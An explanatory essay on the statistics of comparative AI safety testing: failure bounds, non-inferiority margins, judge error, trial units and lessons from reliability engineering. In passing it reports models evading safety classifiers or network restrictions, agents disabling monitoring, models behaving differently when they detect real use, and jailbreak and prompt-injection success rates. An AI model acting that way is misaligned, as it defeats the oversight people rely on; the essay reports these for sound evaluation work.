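# How Many High-Stakes Test Cases Are Needed to Show That One AI Model Is Safer Than Another

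## What the claim "B is safer than A" has to specify

In a comparative safety test, evaluators run two AI models on cases in which a model could do serious harm, count each model's failures, and infer from the counts whether one fails less often. The failures that matter most, such as usable help with a biological weapon or an agent that disables its own monitoring, tend to be rare, so evaluators often see none from either model in several hundred cases. The number of cases they need depends on the exact claim they want to support. Here A is the older or reference model, and B is the candidate that someone calls safer.

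Most of the methods predate language models. Reliability engineers run a component many times without a failure to show that it fails rarely, and software safety specialists adopted the same reasoning for programs that control aircraft or reactors. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies twelve reliability metrics from safety-critical engineering to 14 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The practice of comparing two treatments comes from medicine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and that failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for adequately sized trials with a plan registered in advance.

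A claim that one model is safer than another has to specify the kind of harm and the size of difference that would count. Developers publish comparisons between new models and their predecessors, and these rarely favor one model on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, compares it with Claude Opus 5. The newer model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often, with the decline mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its election integrity results were slightly lower, but "within the margin of error".

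### Trials, failures and the two errors

A trial is one independent run of a model on a test case. A judge, either a person or another language model, scores each trial as failure or no failure. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a model fails a trial whose test case is drawn from a stated distribution, and pA and pB are its values for the two models. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they infer which values of p could plausibly have produced the k failures they observe in n trials.

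The claim has to specify the distribution of test cases it covers. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a longer technical publication, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider universe is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the wider universe. A claim about catastrophic failures almost always concerns the wider universe.

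Trials are independent if, for a model with a given p, the outcome of one does not change the chances in another. (Twenty rewordings of one request usually violate this, with consequences that a later section works out.) For independent trials with the same p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(k failures in n trials) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When k is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1% of trials will fail about three times, on average, in 299 trials, and its chance of not failing at all is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 5%. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in a thousand trials has a 59% chance of getting through 520 trials, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, without a failure.

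An evaluator can make two errors: pass an unsafe model, or fail a safe one. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%, and B passes only if it completes 299 trials without a failure. A model exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time. A model with a failure rate p of 0.1% fails the test 26% of the time, and one with p = 0.5% fails it 78% of the time. Power is the chance that a test will support a claim when the claim is true by a stated amount, so this rule's power is 74% against p = 0.1% and 22% against p = 0.5%. A longer test that tolerates a few failures can raise the power while still passing a model at the limit only 5% of the time.

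After testing, evaluators can also report an upper confidence bound on p, computed by a method whose bounds lie above the true p at a stated rate, such as 95%, in repeated use. With no failures in 520 trials, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.57%. The rule of three, 3/n, gives nearly the same number with simpler arithmetic. The 95% describes the method over many uses, so it is not the probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.57%. Calculating that probability requires a starting belief about p, which the binomial model does not supply.

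Low statistical power is a problem even in careful studies. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tests six models as agents under different system prompts, with about 252 trials for each model and condition. That is enough to detect differences of at least 10 to 13 percentage points with the conventional 80% power. This may be sufficient for common misbehaviour, but a model that fails catastrophically on 1% of trials can improve by at most one percentage point, which is too small a difference for a study of this size to detect reliably.

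### Four claims that "safer" can stand for

People use the word "safer" for at least four statements. Each has its own formula:

- **B is below a fixed limit L:** pB < L
- **B fails less often than A:** pB < pA
- **B fails less often by a stated factor f, greater than 1:** pB < pA / f
- **B is no worse than A within a margin m, greater than 1:** pB ≤ m × pA

The last of these is a claim of non-inferiority, and m is the non-inferiority margin, the largest factor by which B may be worse than A and still count as no worse. The table uses a few invented pairs of rates to show how much the four claims can differ when L = 0.1%, f = 2 and m = 1.25.

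| pA | pB | pB < L | pB < pA | pB < pA / 2 | pB ≤ 1.25 × pA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | true | false | false | false |
| 2% | 0.8% | false | true | true | true |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | true | false | false | true |
| 0.05% | 0.04% | true | true | false | true |

In the top row, B is comfortably within the limit but fails five times as often as A. A company could defend releasing B, but not by calling it safer than A. For a real example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic released it based on a judgement about acceptable risk that did not require it to beat its predecessor in every category. In the second row, B fails less than half as often as A, but its failure rate is still eight times the limit.

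A reader can learn something about pB / pA from a relative figure alone, but not whether pB is below any given limit. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what developers had disclosed about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For Gemini 3, Google reported improvements over earlier models, but not the absolute rates at which attacks succeeded for each place where they can enter. Anthropic published those rates for Claude Opus 4.6, and they ranged from 0% to 78.6%.

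The claims also require different numbers of trials. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%. When pA is 1%, detecting that B has half the failure rate of A takes about 3,679 trials on each model, at 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive. If B really fails half as often, a test of this size has a good chance of showing pB < pA, but not pB < pA / 2. The second claim is false when pB is exactly half of pA, so a sound test would accept it only 5% of the time. Reports that a test "can detect a halving" can be misread as saying that it can show pB < pA / 2.

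Regulators are wary of non-inferiority claims, even though these seem more modest than claims of superiority. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, expresses both kinds of comparison through a 95% confidence interval. For failure rates, where smaller is better, the interval for the ratio pB / pA must lie wholly below 1 to show that B is safer, and wholly below a margin m to show that B is non-inferior. Either way, the risk of a false conclusion is 2.5%. The margin is difficult to choose. The older guideline that this draft would replace already required it to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds, and the draft strongly discourages setting or changing it after the data are in. If a sponsor cannot run a trial large enough for a meaningful margin, the draft says that it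 is "not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin" and that the sponsor should acknowledge that non-inferiority cannot feasibly be shown. This situation will be common in tests for catastrophic failures of AI models.

A claim that one model is no less safe than another already has legal consequences for AI developers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which, among other things, exempts the company from independent external evaluation. To do so, the company must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error, though minor increases are allowed if they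 do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. It must add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but the Code gives no number for that margin.

In terms of the four formulas, this is a weak test of pB ≤ m × pA. Capability scores limit what a model could do but don't show how often it fails, and knowing of no difference doesn't establish how large a difference could be. The Code is stricter about the reference model, which must have gone through the full risk assessment itself unless it was on the market before the Code. That restriction matters because margins compound. If each new model were allowed to fail up to 1.25 times as often as the last, five releases could triple the failure rate even though every model passed its comparison.

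### Why the two tests have to match

Kaur points out that the values an evaluator observes for pA and pB depend not only on the models but also on the procedure used to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way responses are sampled. Changing any of these changes the number, even when the model stays the same. A difference between pA and pB can therefore be attributed to the models only if the other factors are the same for both.

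*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to draw out harmful behaviour. The usual statistic is the attack success rate, which the paper treats as an estimate of an underlying probability. A threat model defines that probability by specifying a criterion for success, a distribution over the harmful goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. Comparing two models' rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the difference between the underlying probabilities bears on the claim. The second, measurement validity, is that the observed rates measure those probabilities.

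Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks, methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, on Meta's open model Llama 2 13B Chat. One method sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking one, and counted a success if the judge agreed. Its success rate was 0.89. The other method searched for 500 steps for a string to append to the prompt, then drew one response. Its success rate was 0.31. But if a prompt has even a 1% chance of success per response, 392 attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. When they reran the sampling experiment, the success rate per response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all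 settings, so much of the attack's apparent power came from the number of tries.

That case compares attacks, but the same mistake would be worse in a comparison of models. An evaluator who drew fifty responses per prompt from A and one from B could make B look far safer even if the two were equally safe. Unfair elicitation can be harder to notice, since it can occur even when both models get identical prompts. If testers spend months finding prompts that break A and then run them on B, they have tested B only against transferred attacks, and its advantage may disappear once someone attacks it directly. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the developers have trained the newer system on the benchmark itself without the evaluators' knowledge.

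Red-teaming effort needs to be strong as well as equal across the two models. In clinical trials, assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. According to the draft from the European Medicines Agency, a trial without it makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely, but not a false finding of superiority. Weak red teaming has the same effect, because if nobody can make either model fail, B will seem no worse than A, particularly where the margin is a difference in percentage points. It also makes a model more likely to fall below a fixed limit. Under the Code of Practice on artificialintelligenceact.eu, evaluators should be at least as good at elicitation as the relevant misusers, and should test the model with the tools and software it will have in use.

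The judge is the part of the set-up that causes most trouble when failures are rare. If a judge catches a fraction TPR of true failures and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of harmless responses, the expected failure rate in the report is

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct two systems with the same true failure rate, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. One system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. At low failure rates, the second term is much larger than the first. If pA = 0.1%, pB = 0.3%, and the judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses from either model, the observed rates are about 1.1% and 1.3%. B fails three times as often as A but looks only 18% worse. If the judge instead flags only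 0.5% of B's harmless responses, B's observed rate is 0.8%, and it looks safer than A.

Judges do make different errors on different models. One jailbreak study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues found that its judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, an error that was rare on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave jailbreak success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the ranking. A single judge can also change its verdict when it scores the same item again. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) takes 5% as the typical rate at which Claude or Gemini judges do this. When only a few responses are flagged, people can re-examine all of them, and for catastrophic failures they should. Failures that the judge missed are harder to find because they are among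 thousands of responses that nobody reads.

### Choosing what counts as one trial

The n in every formula above counts trials, and evaluators have to decide what one trial is. The choice depends partly on what they can practically repeat, but it also determines what they can conclude from the results.

If the unit is a sampled response, p is the chance that a user who sends this kind of request gets a harmful answer. If the unit is a prompt sampled several times, p is the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in that many tries. These two definitions can rank models differently. Suppose A gives a harmful response 1% of the time on every prompt, while B does so every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both models have a 1% failure rate per response, but with 392 responses per prompt, A fails on 98% of prompts and B on 1%.

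Kaur found that a real disclosure, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, mixed the two units, prompts and responses. Claude 2 is an early model, but the reporting problem is still relevant. The card reports that four of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for this per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%, which is informative. But the evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the per-response rate, which is closer to a claim about deployment because users receive responses.

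For agents, which act through software tools over many steps, the natural unit is the whole task. An agent can say nothing objectionable in conversation and still do damage in step forty of a task, and *Mind the GAP* found that text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety. Measured rates are lower when the unit is smaller. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions in internal use, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. A completion is one output of the model, and a long task can contain hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% per completion and the attempts were spread evenly and independently, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include one. The two models would also have comparable rates per task only if they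 take similar numbers of steps and their attempts cluster in similar ways.

The largest unit is the red-team campaign, a sustained effort by one person or team to break the model. A tester who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. On Kaur's definition, a second trial means starting over with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing across. Published figures often give hours of effort instead, which don't show how many independent attempts were made. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's first system card for GPT-5 reported over 5,000 hours of red teaming, shared among more than 400 outside testers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an independent evaluation group, proposes as a condition for release that thousands of hours of red teaming find no universal jailbreak.

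A campaign comes closest to what a determined attacker does, and one failed campaign can be strong evidence. Kaur illustrates this with made-up rates. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against B if B is acceptable as if B is unsafe. If the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the failed campaign is weak evidence. Evaluators therefore need to know how the same team fares against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this. Without that information, evaluators can still apply the binomial formula to the campaigns, but there are never many of them. Ten independent campaigns without a success leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next one succeeds.

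## Bounding one model's failure rate when no failure is seen

The 26% bound for ten unsuccessful campaigns and the 299 trials for a 1% limit come from the same equation, solved for different unknowns. Suppose evaluators want to show that a model's failure probability is below a limit L, and will pass the model only if it completes n trials without failing. They choose α, the largest chance they will accept of passing a model whose failure probability is L or higher. Reliability engineers call this chance the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk.

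A model passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Of all the models that ought to fail, the one exactly at the limit therefore has the best chance of passing, and the test is strict enough if

(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − L), a negative number that reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − L)

When L is small, ln(1 − L) is almost exactly −L. Since ln 0.05 is −3.00 and ln 0.01 is −4.61, evaluators need about 3/L trials at 95% confidence and 4.6/L at 99%.

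| Limit L | Trials without a failure, 95% confidence | Trials without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The number of trials needed depends far more on the failure-rate limit than on the confidence level. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires about 50% more trials, while a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many.

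Kaur compares these numbers with eight public test suites. Seven are large enough to support a 1% limit. The largest, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, would bound a model's failure rate at 0.14%, or 1 in 701, if the model passed every question. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials on average would pass every question 81% of the time. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most anyone could feasibly run. That is too few to support a limit of 1 in 100,000, because a model with exactly that failure rate would pass every trial 37% of the time. The 100,000-trial maximum is a judgement about cost. Evaluators could exceed it with short automated prompts, but few could afford 100,000 agent tasks that each take hours.

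### The rule of three and the success run

Solved for p instead of n, the same equation gives the upper confidence bound after a test without failures:

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this form for small clinical studies, where an adverse event may well not occur. The rule of three, 3/n, is cautious because it gives a higher bound than the exact calculation. For ten trials it gives 30% instead of 26%, and for thirty trials it gives 10% instead of 9.5%.

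The rule became widely known through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Alright?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgical record that was still perfect and a vaccine trial with no major side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, medical authors had already discussed the rule by 1975, and its origin is unknown. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many surgeons were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

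Engineers derived the same formula by counting successes. In success-run testing, they choose a reliability R, equal to 1 − L, and a confidence C, equal to 1 − α, and run a component n = ln(1 − C) / ln R times without a failure. At 95% reliability and 95% confidence, the formula gives 59 runs, rounded up. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), a paper on fine-tuned language models, takes its sample sizes from this practice and cites a 1941 article by the statistician Samuel Wilks on setting tolerance limits.

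Safety standards for software use it too. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. For a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the highest integrity level covers failure probabilities from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000. The table requires 300,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, which is 3/L with L set at the stricter end of that range. A developer would need only a tenth as many, 30,000, to show that the failure probability is below the range's upper limit of 1 in 10,000.

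An upper bound can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that were not seen in trials and were reported only after the drug was on sale. If the trials had 500 patients, the bound is 0.6% even if the true rate is one in a million, so the rarest side effects can appear more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95% bound adopted out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in a further prediction or decision. Ranking models by their bounds would be a similar mistake. If A completed 3,000 test cases without a failure and B completed 300, A's bound is 0.1% and B's is 1%, but only because A was tested on more cases.

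### Plans that allow a failure or two

The formula for n limits the consumer's risk and ignores the producer's. To see how a good model fares, suppose that its failure probability is L / f, so that it is f times as safe as the limit requires. Its chance of completing the zero-failure test is very nearly

α^(1/f)

The number of trials no longer appears in the formula, so the 299-trial test's results hold at 95% confidence for any small limit. A model twice as safe as the limit has a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. For a 90% chance, the model has to be about 28 times as safe as the limit (f ≈ 28). A developer who has to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs a true rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. Adding trials to a zero-failure test lowers the chance of passing, since every extra trial is another chance to fail.

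The remedy is to add trials and also allow some failures. When L is small, the number of failures a model at the limit produces follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = nL. If the plan allows one failure, the consumer's risk is the chance of seeing none or one, and the evaluator solves

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m) = 0.05

which gives m = 4.74, or about 4.7/L trials. For two failures, the bracket becomes 1 + m + m²/2, and the answer is about 6.3/L trials. The next table compares the three plans for a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

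| Failures allowed | Trials | Passes if twice as safe as L | Passes if 5 times as safe | Passes if 10 times as safe | Safety factor for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% | 28 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% | 9 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% | 6 |

Allowing one failure instead of none helps the most. The test needs 58% more trials, but a model can then have a 90% chance of passing if it is 9 times as safe as the limit, instead of 28 times. Each further allowed failure helps less. For a model that is only twice as safe as the limit to have a 90% chance of passing, the test needs about 25.5/L trials with up to 17 failures allowed, which is more than eight times the length of the zero-failure test.

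Whether evaluators can use such a plan depends on how severe a failure is. Two instances of usable help with a weapon in 6,294 trials would not justify releasing a model, so for the worst harms the zero-failure test is often the only acceptable one, and developers have to accept its high producer's risk. Allowing some failures makes more sense when they are serious but survivable. In either case, evaluators have to set the number of allowed failures before testing. If they plan 299 trials for a 1% limit, see one failure and then extend the test to the 473 trials of the one-failure plan, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

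The same reasoning gives a bound when failures do occur. If k failures are seen in n trials, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the largest failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have probability at least α. One failure in 299 trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.6%, compared with 1.0% for none.

### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not demonstrate the reliability expected of the most critical software. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating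 that rate at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar figure by asking how long a program will go on working. They assume that failures arrive at a constant rate, treat every rate as equally plausible before the test, and then update on t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of a further t hours without one is

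t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any failure-free period, the program has an even chance of lasting as long again. An observer who starts without other information therefore has to watch it run for 10⁹ hours without failure to conclude that it will probably last another 10⁹ hours. The same calculation applies to trials. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next m will also have none is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). A model that has completed 3,000 trials without a failure has an even chance of getting through another 3,000 and about a 0.03% chance of getting through another ten million.

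Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody starts from such complete ignorance, so they also work out what an observer would have to believe beforehand. In their example, the program should have a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours, but the test lasts only 10³ hours. One set of prior beliefs that supports this median after the test already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting 10⁶ hours. The test raises that chance only to 50%, so almost all the confidence has to come from other sources.

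*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, starts from a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. With one copy of the system on test, engineers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli remark that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

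Both papers also examine whether engineers could reach the same confidence by testing, repairing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement. The faults that cause failures most often are the easiest to find, so each repair tends to help less than the last. Littlewood and Strigini analyse data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli fit a trend to six experimental programs and find that reaching the aircraft requirement would take tens to hundreds of thousands of years for the last fault alone.

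Evidence about how a system was built adds less than developers might hope. If a method has produced an adequate system n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system is adequate at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they judge that it doesn't help enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

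### Replies to the argument

Butler and Finelli give an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can be tested quickly. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so a limit on failures per hour translates into an extremely small limit per input. If a system instead received one input a month, and each test input took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same aircraft requirement would fall from over a million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps much in practice, since slower systems usually need longer to process each input and someone has to check every answer.

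Language models are closer to this exception than flight controllers are, because evaluators can run many copies at once. Three million one-minute trials, enough for a limit of 1 in a million, would take 1,000 copies about 50 hours. The obstacles are then the cost of the trials, the accuracy of the judge and the supply of really different cases. But even a low failure rate per trial can mean many failures for a widely used model. At a rate of 1 in a million, a model that receives ten million requests of the tested kind will fail about ten times.

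A second option is to set a less strict limit on the software's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it appears. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. Testers can demonstrate a limit of 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000 failure-free demands. An AI developer could likewise claim only that limit for a model and rely on monitoring or access controls for further protection.

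This works only if the layers do not fail together. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions of a program each fail independently on one input in a million, a majority vote among them fails on about 3 inputs in 10¹². Knight and Leveson had tested the independence assumption by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Inputs that are hard for one programmer to handle correctly tend to be hard for others too. Similarly, an attack that gets past a model may be more likely than average to get past a monitor built on a similar model. Showing that such joint failures are rare enough brings back the original testing problem.

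In their guidance on airborne software, aviation regulators instead set no numerical limit for software errors and rely on the quality of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini consider this insufficient because the aircraft must still meet a numerical requirement, and nobody can show that the software meets it.

Daniels and Tudor agree with the aviation guidance, and they object to the statistical model behind all the calculations. They argue that a program does not have the same failure probability every time it runs. One with a 16-bit counter could work 65,535 times and then be certain to fail on the next run. One that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure and break the following day. Running a million copies for an hour is also not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, because faults that build up over time never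 appear in the short runs.

The usual defence, which Daniels and Tudor attribute to Ladkin and Littlewood, is that a program's response to an input may be fixed, but nobody knows when an input that makes it fail will arrive. This defence is fairly strong for tests of language models, because evaluators can keep p constant by drawing each case at random and starting each trial from a fresh state. It is weaker for an agent that keeps memory between tasks. It is also weaker for a model that misbehaves only after a certain date or when it detects signs of real use, because more trials cannot reveal the failure if that condition never occurs in them.

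A test plan can allow failures from the start, so Daniels and Tudor overstate the mathematics when they also claim that the statistics require a test without any failures and that engineers must start again after one. They are right, though, that the trial count applies to only one version of the model. An evaluator who finds a failure, retrains the model and keeps the earlier trials is combining results from two different models.

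### When each trial is a training run

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues applied the failure-count bound to training. Companies often retrain a fine-tuned model with the same set-up, for example for each new customer or whenever new data arrive. Most runs produce a working model, but some fail, and the failure may go unnoticed. For example, a detector of false statements that has collapsed in training may flag nothing, just as a working detector would if there were no false statements to find. Choi and colleagues surveyed the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models and found that only three reported results from more than one training run and none reported how often training fails.

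They define a model recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw, including the base model, training data, procedure and software. One trial is a complete training run with a fresh random seed, and a failure is a run whose model scores below a stated bar on a fixed set of evaluation data. They propose adding a recipe card to a model's documentation that gives the number of runs, the number of failures and the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the bound is within a stated tolerance, the card lists the claim as established. The publisher has to choose the bar, the tolerance and the number of runs beforehand, and count every run, including discarded ones. With a tolerance of 10% and 90% confidence, a recipe needs 22 runs without a failure, or 59 with at most two.

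To test the idea, Choi and colleagues trained detectors of false statements under 36 recipes, 59 times each. One recipe, based on the small language model BERT-base, had no failures, which put an upper bound of 3.8% on its failure rate. Another, based on DeBERTa-v3-base, failed in three runs, or 5%. That was below the 10% tolerance, but the upper bound was 11.0%, so the runs did not establish that its failure rate was within the tolerance. A recipe for RoBERTa-large had an average score of 0.884, above the bar of 0.70, but failed in 12 of its 59 runs. Of the 27 recipes whose average cleared the bar, 15 failed in more than 10% of their runs. The recipe card approved none of those 15 and 9 of the other 12.

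The producer's risk is a problem here, as in any other test. A recipe that fails in 5% of runs, half the tolerance, has a 32% chance of approval with 22 runs and a 43% chance with 59. An 80% chance of approval takes 128 runs. Repeated runs are practical for small models, but nobody could retrain a frontier model even 59 times for this purpose. That many runs took about seven minutes for BERT-base and 2.6 hours for the much larger Qwen3-14B.

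The claim covers only future runs of the same recipe, scored on the same evaluation data against the same bar. It does not extend to other data. The BERT-base recipe had no failures in 59 runs on question answering, but when Choi and colleagues applied it to dialogue, it failed in 20 of 29. The claim also does not bound how often any one of the resulting models will make a mistake in use, since a model can clear a bar of 0.70 and still be wrong about many individual cases. Likewise, a bound on one trained model does not apply to its recipe. If evaluators run B through 3,000 cases without a failure, they have 3,000 trials of that model but only one of the recipe, so the bound of 0.1% does not carry over to the next version that the developer trains in the same way.

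## Comparing two models by counting failures

An upper bound describes only one model. To compare A and B, evaluators need results from both, and at least one model has to fail a test case.

### Why two clean records cannot rank two models

If evaluators run A and B through 3,000 cases each and neither model fails, then by the rule of three each failure probability is below about 0.1%. But the results don't give a lower bound above zero for either model, because a model that could never fail would have produced the same result. The ratio pB / pA could therefore be anything. A may fail once in 2,000 trials and B once in two million, or the other way round.

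The algebra confirms this. When failures are rare, the chance of two clean records of n trials each is very nearly

e^(−n × (pA + pB))

When both models are tested for the same length of time, the chance that neither fails depends only on the sum of their failure rates. Swapping the rates leaves that chance unchanged, so we can't use two clean records to tell which model is safer. Testing one model for longer doesn't help, because whatever the ratio between the rates, both could be small enough to make two clean records almost certain.

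Medical statisticians face the same problem when they pool trials in which nobody in either group was harmed. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, explains in its handbook that such trials do not show the direction or size of a relative effect, so the standard practice is to leave them out when estimating a ratio.

Many statistical programs add 0.5 to every cell of a table of results to avoid dividing by zero, so they can produce a ratio even when neither model has failed. If A completes 300 cases and B completes 3,000, both without a failure, the program compares 0.5 in 301 with 0.5 in 3,001 and estimates that B fails about a tenth as often as A, solely because B was tested on ten times as many cases.

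Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2007), in *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, argue instead that pooled analyses should keep these trials. They point out that analysts already include them when measuring the difference between two risks and drop them only when measuring a ratio. Two clean records do limit how much higher B's failure rate could be than A's. Since pA cannot be negative, pB − pA is at most pB, which is below 0.1% after 3,000 clean trials. Evaluators could truthfully report that B's failure rate exceeds A's by less than 0.1 percentage points. But if A fails once in 100,000 trials, B could fail about a hundred times as often and still satisfy that claim.

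When two test records contain no failures, the result of a significance test is easy to misread. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compares how models judge engineering problems under different prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged none of 20 valid problems under either of two prompts. The P-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the prompts were equivalent, was 1. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −16 to +16 percentage points, so the result was compatible with a large difference in either direction.

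### The conditional test

Once failures occur, evaluators can ask how they divide between the models. Suppose each model completes n trials and the two have K failures in total. When failures are rare, the counts follow Poisson distributions with means n × pA and n × pB. Dividing the probability of a particular split by the probability of K failures in total leaves a binomial distribution, in which each failure belongs to B with probability

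pB / (pA + pB)

The number of trials cancels out. If the two models are equally safe, this probability is one half, and the K failures divide between them like the results of K coin tosses. Evaluators therefore calculate how often K tosses would give B as few failures as it had, or fewer. Statisticians call this the conditional test because it takes K as given. (Fisher's exact test is the version for counts too high for the Poisson approximation.)

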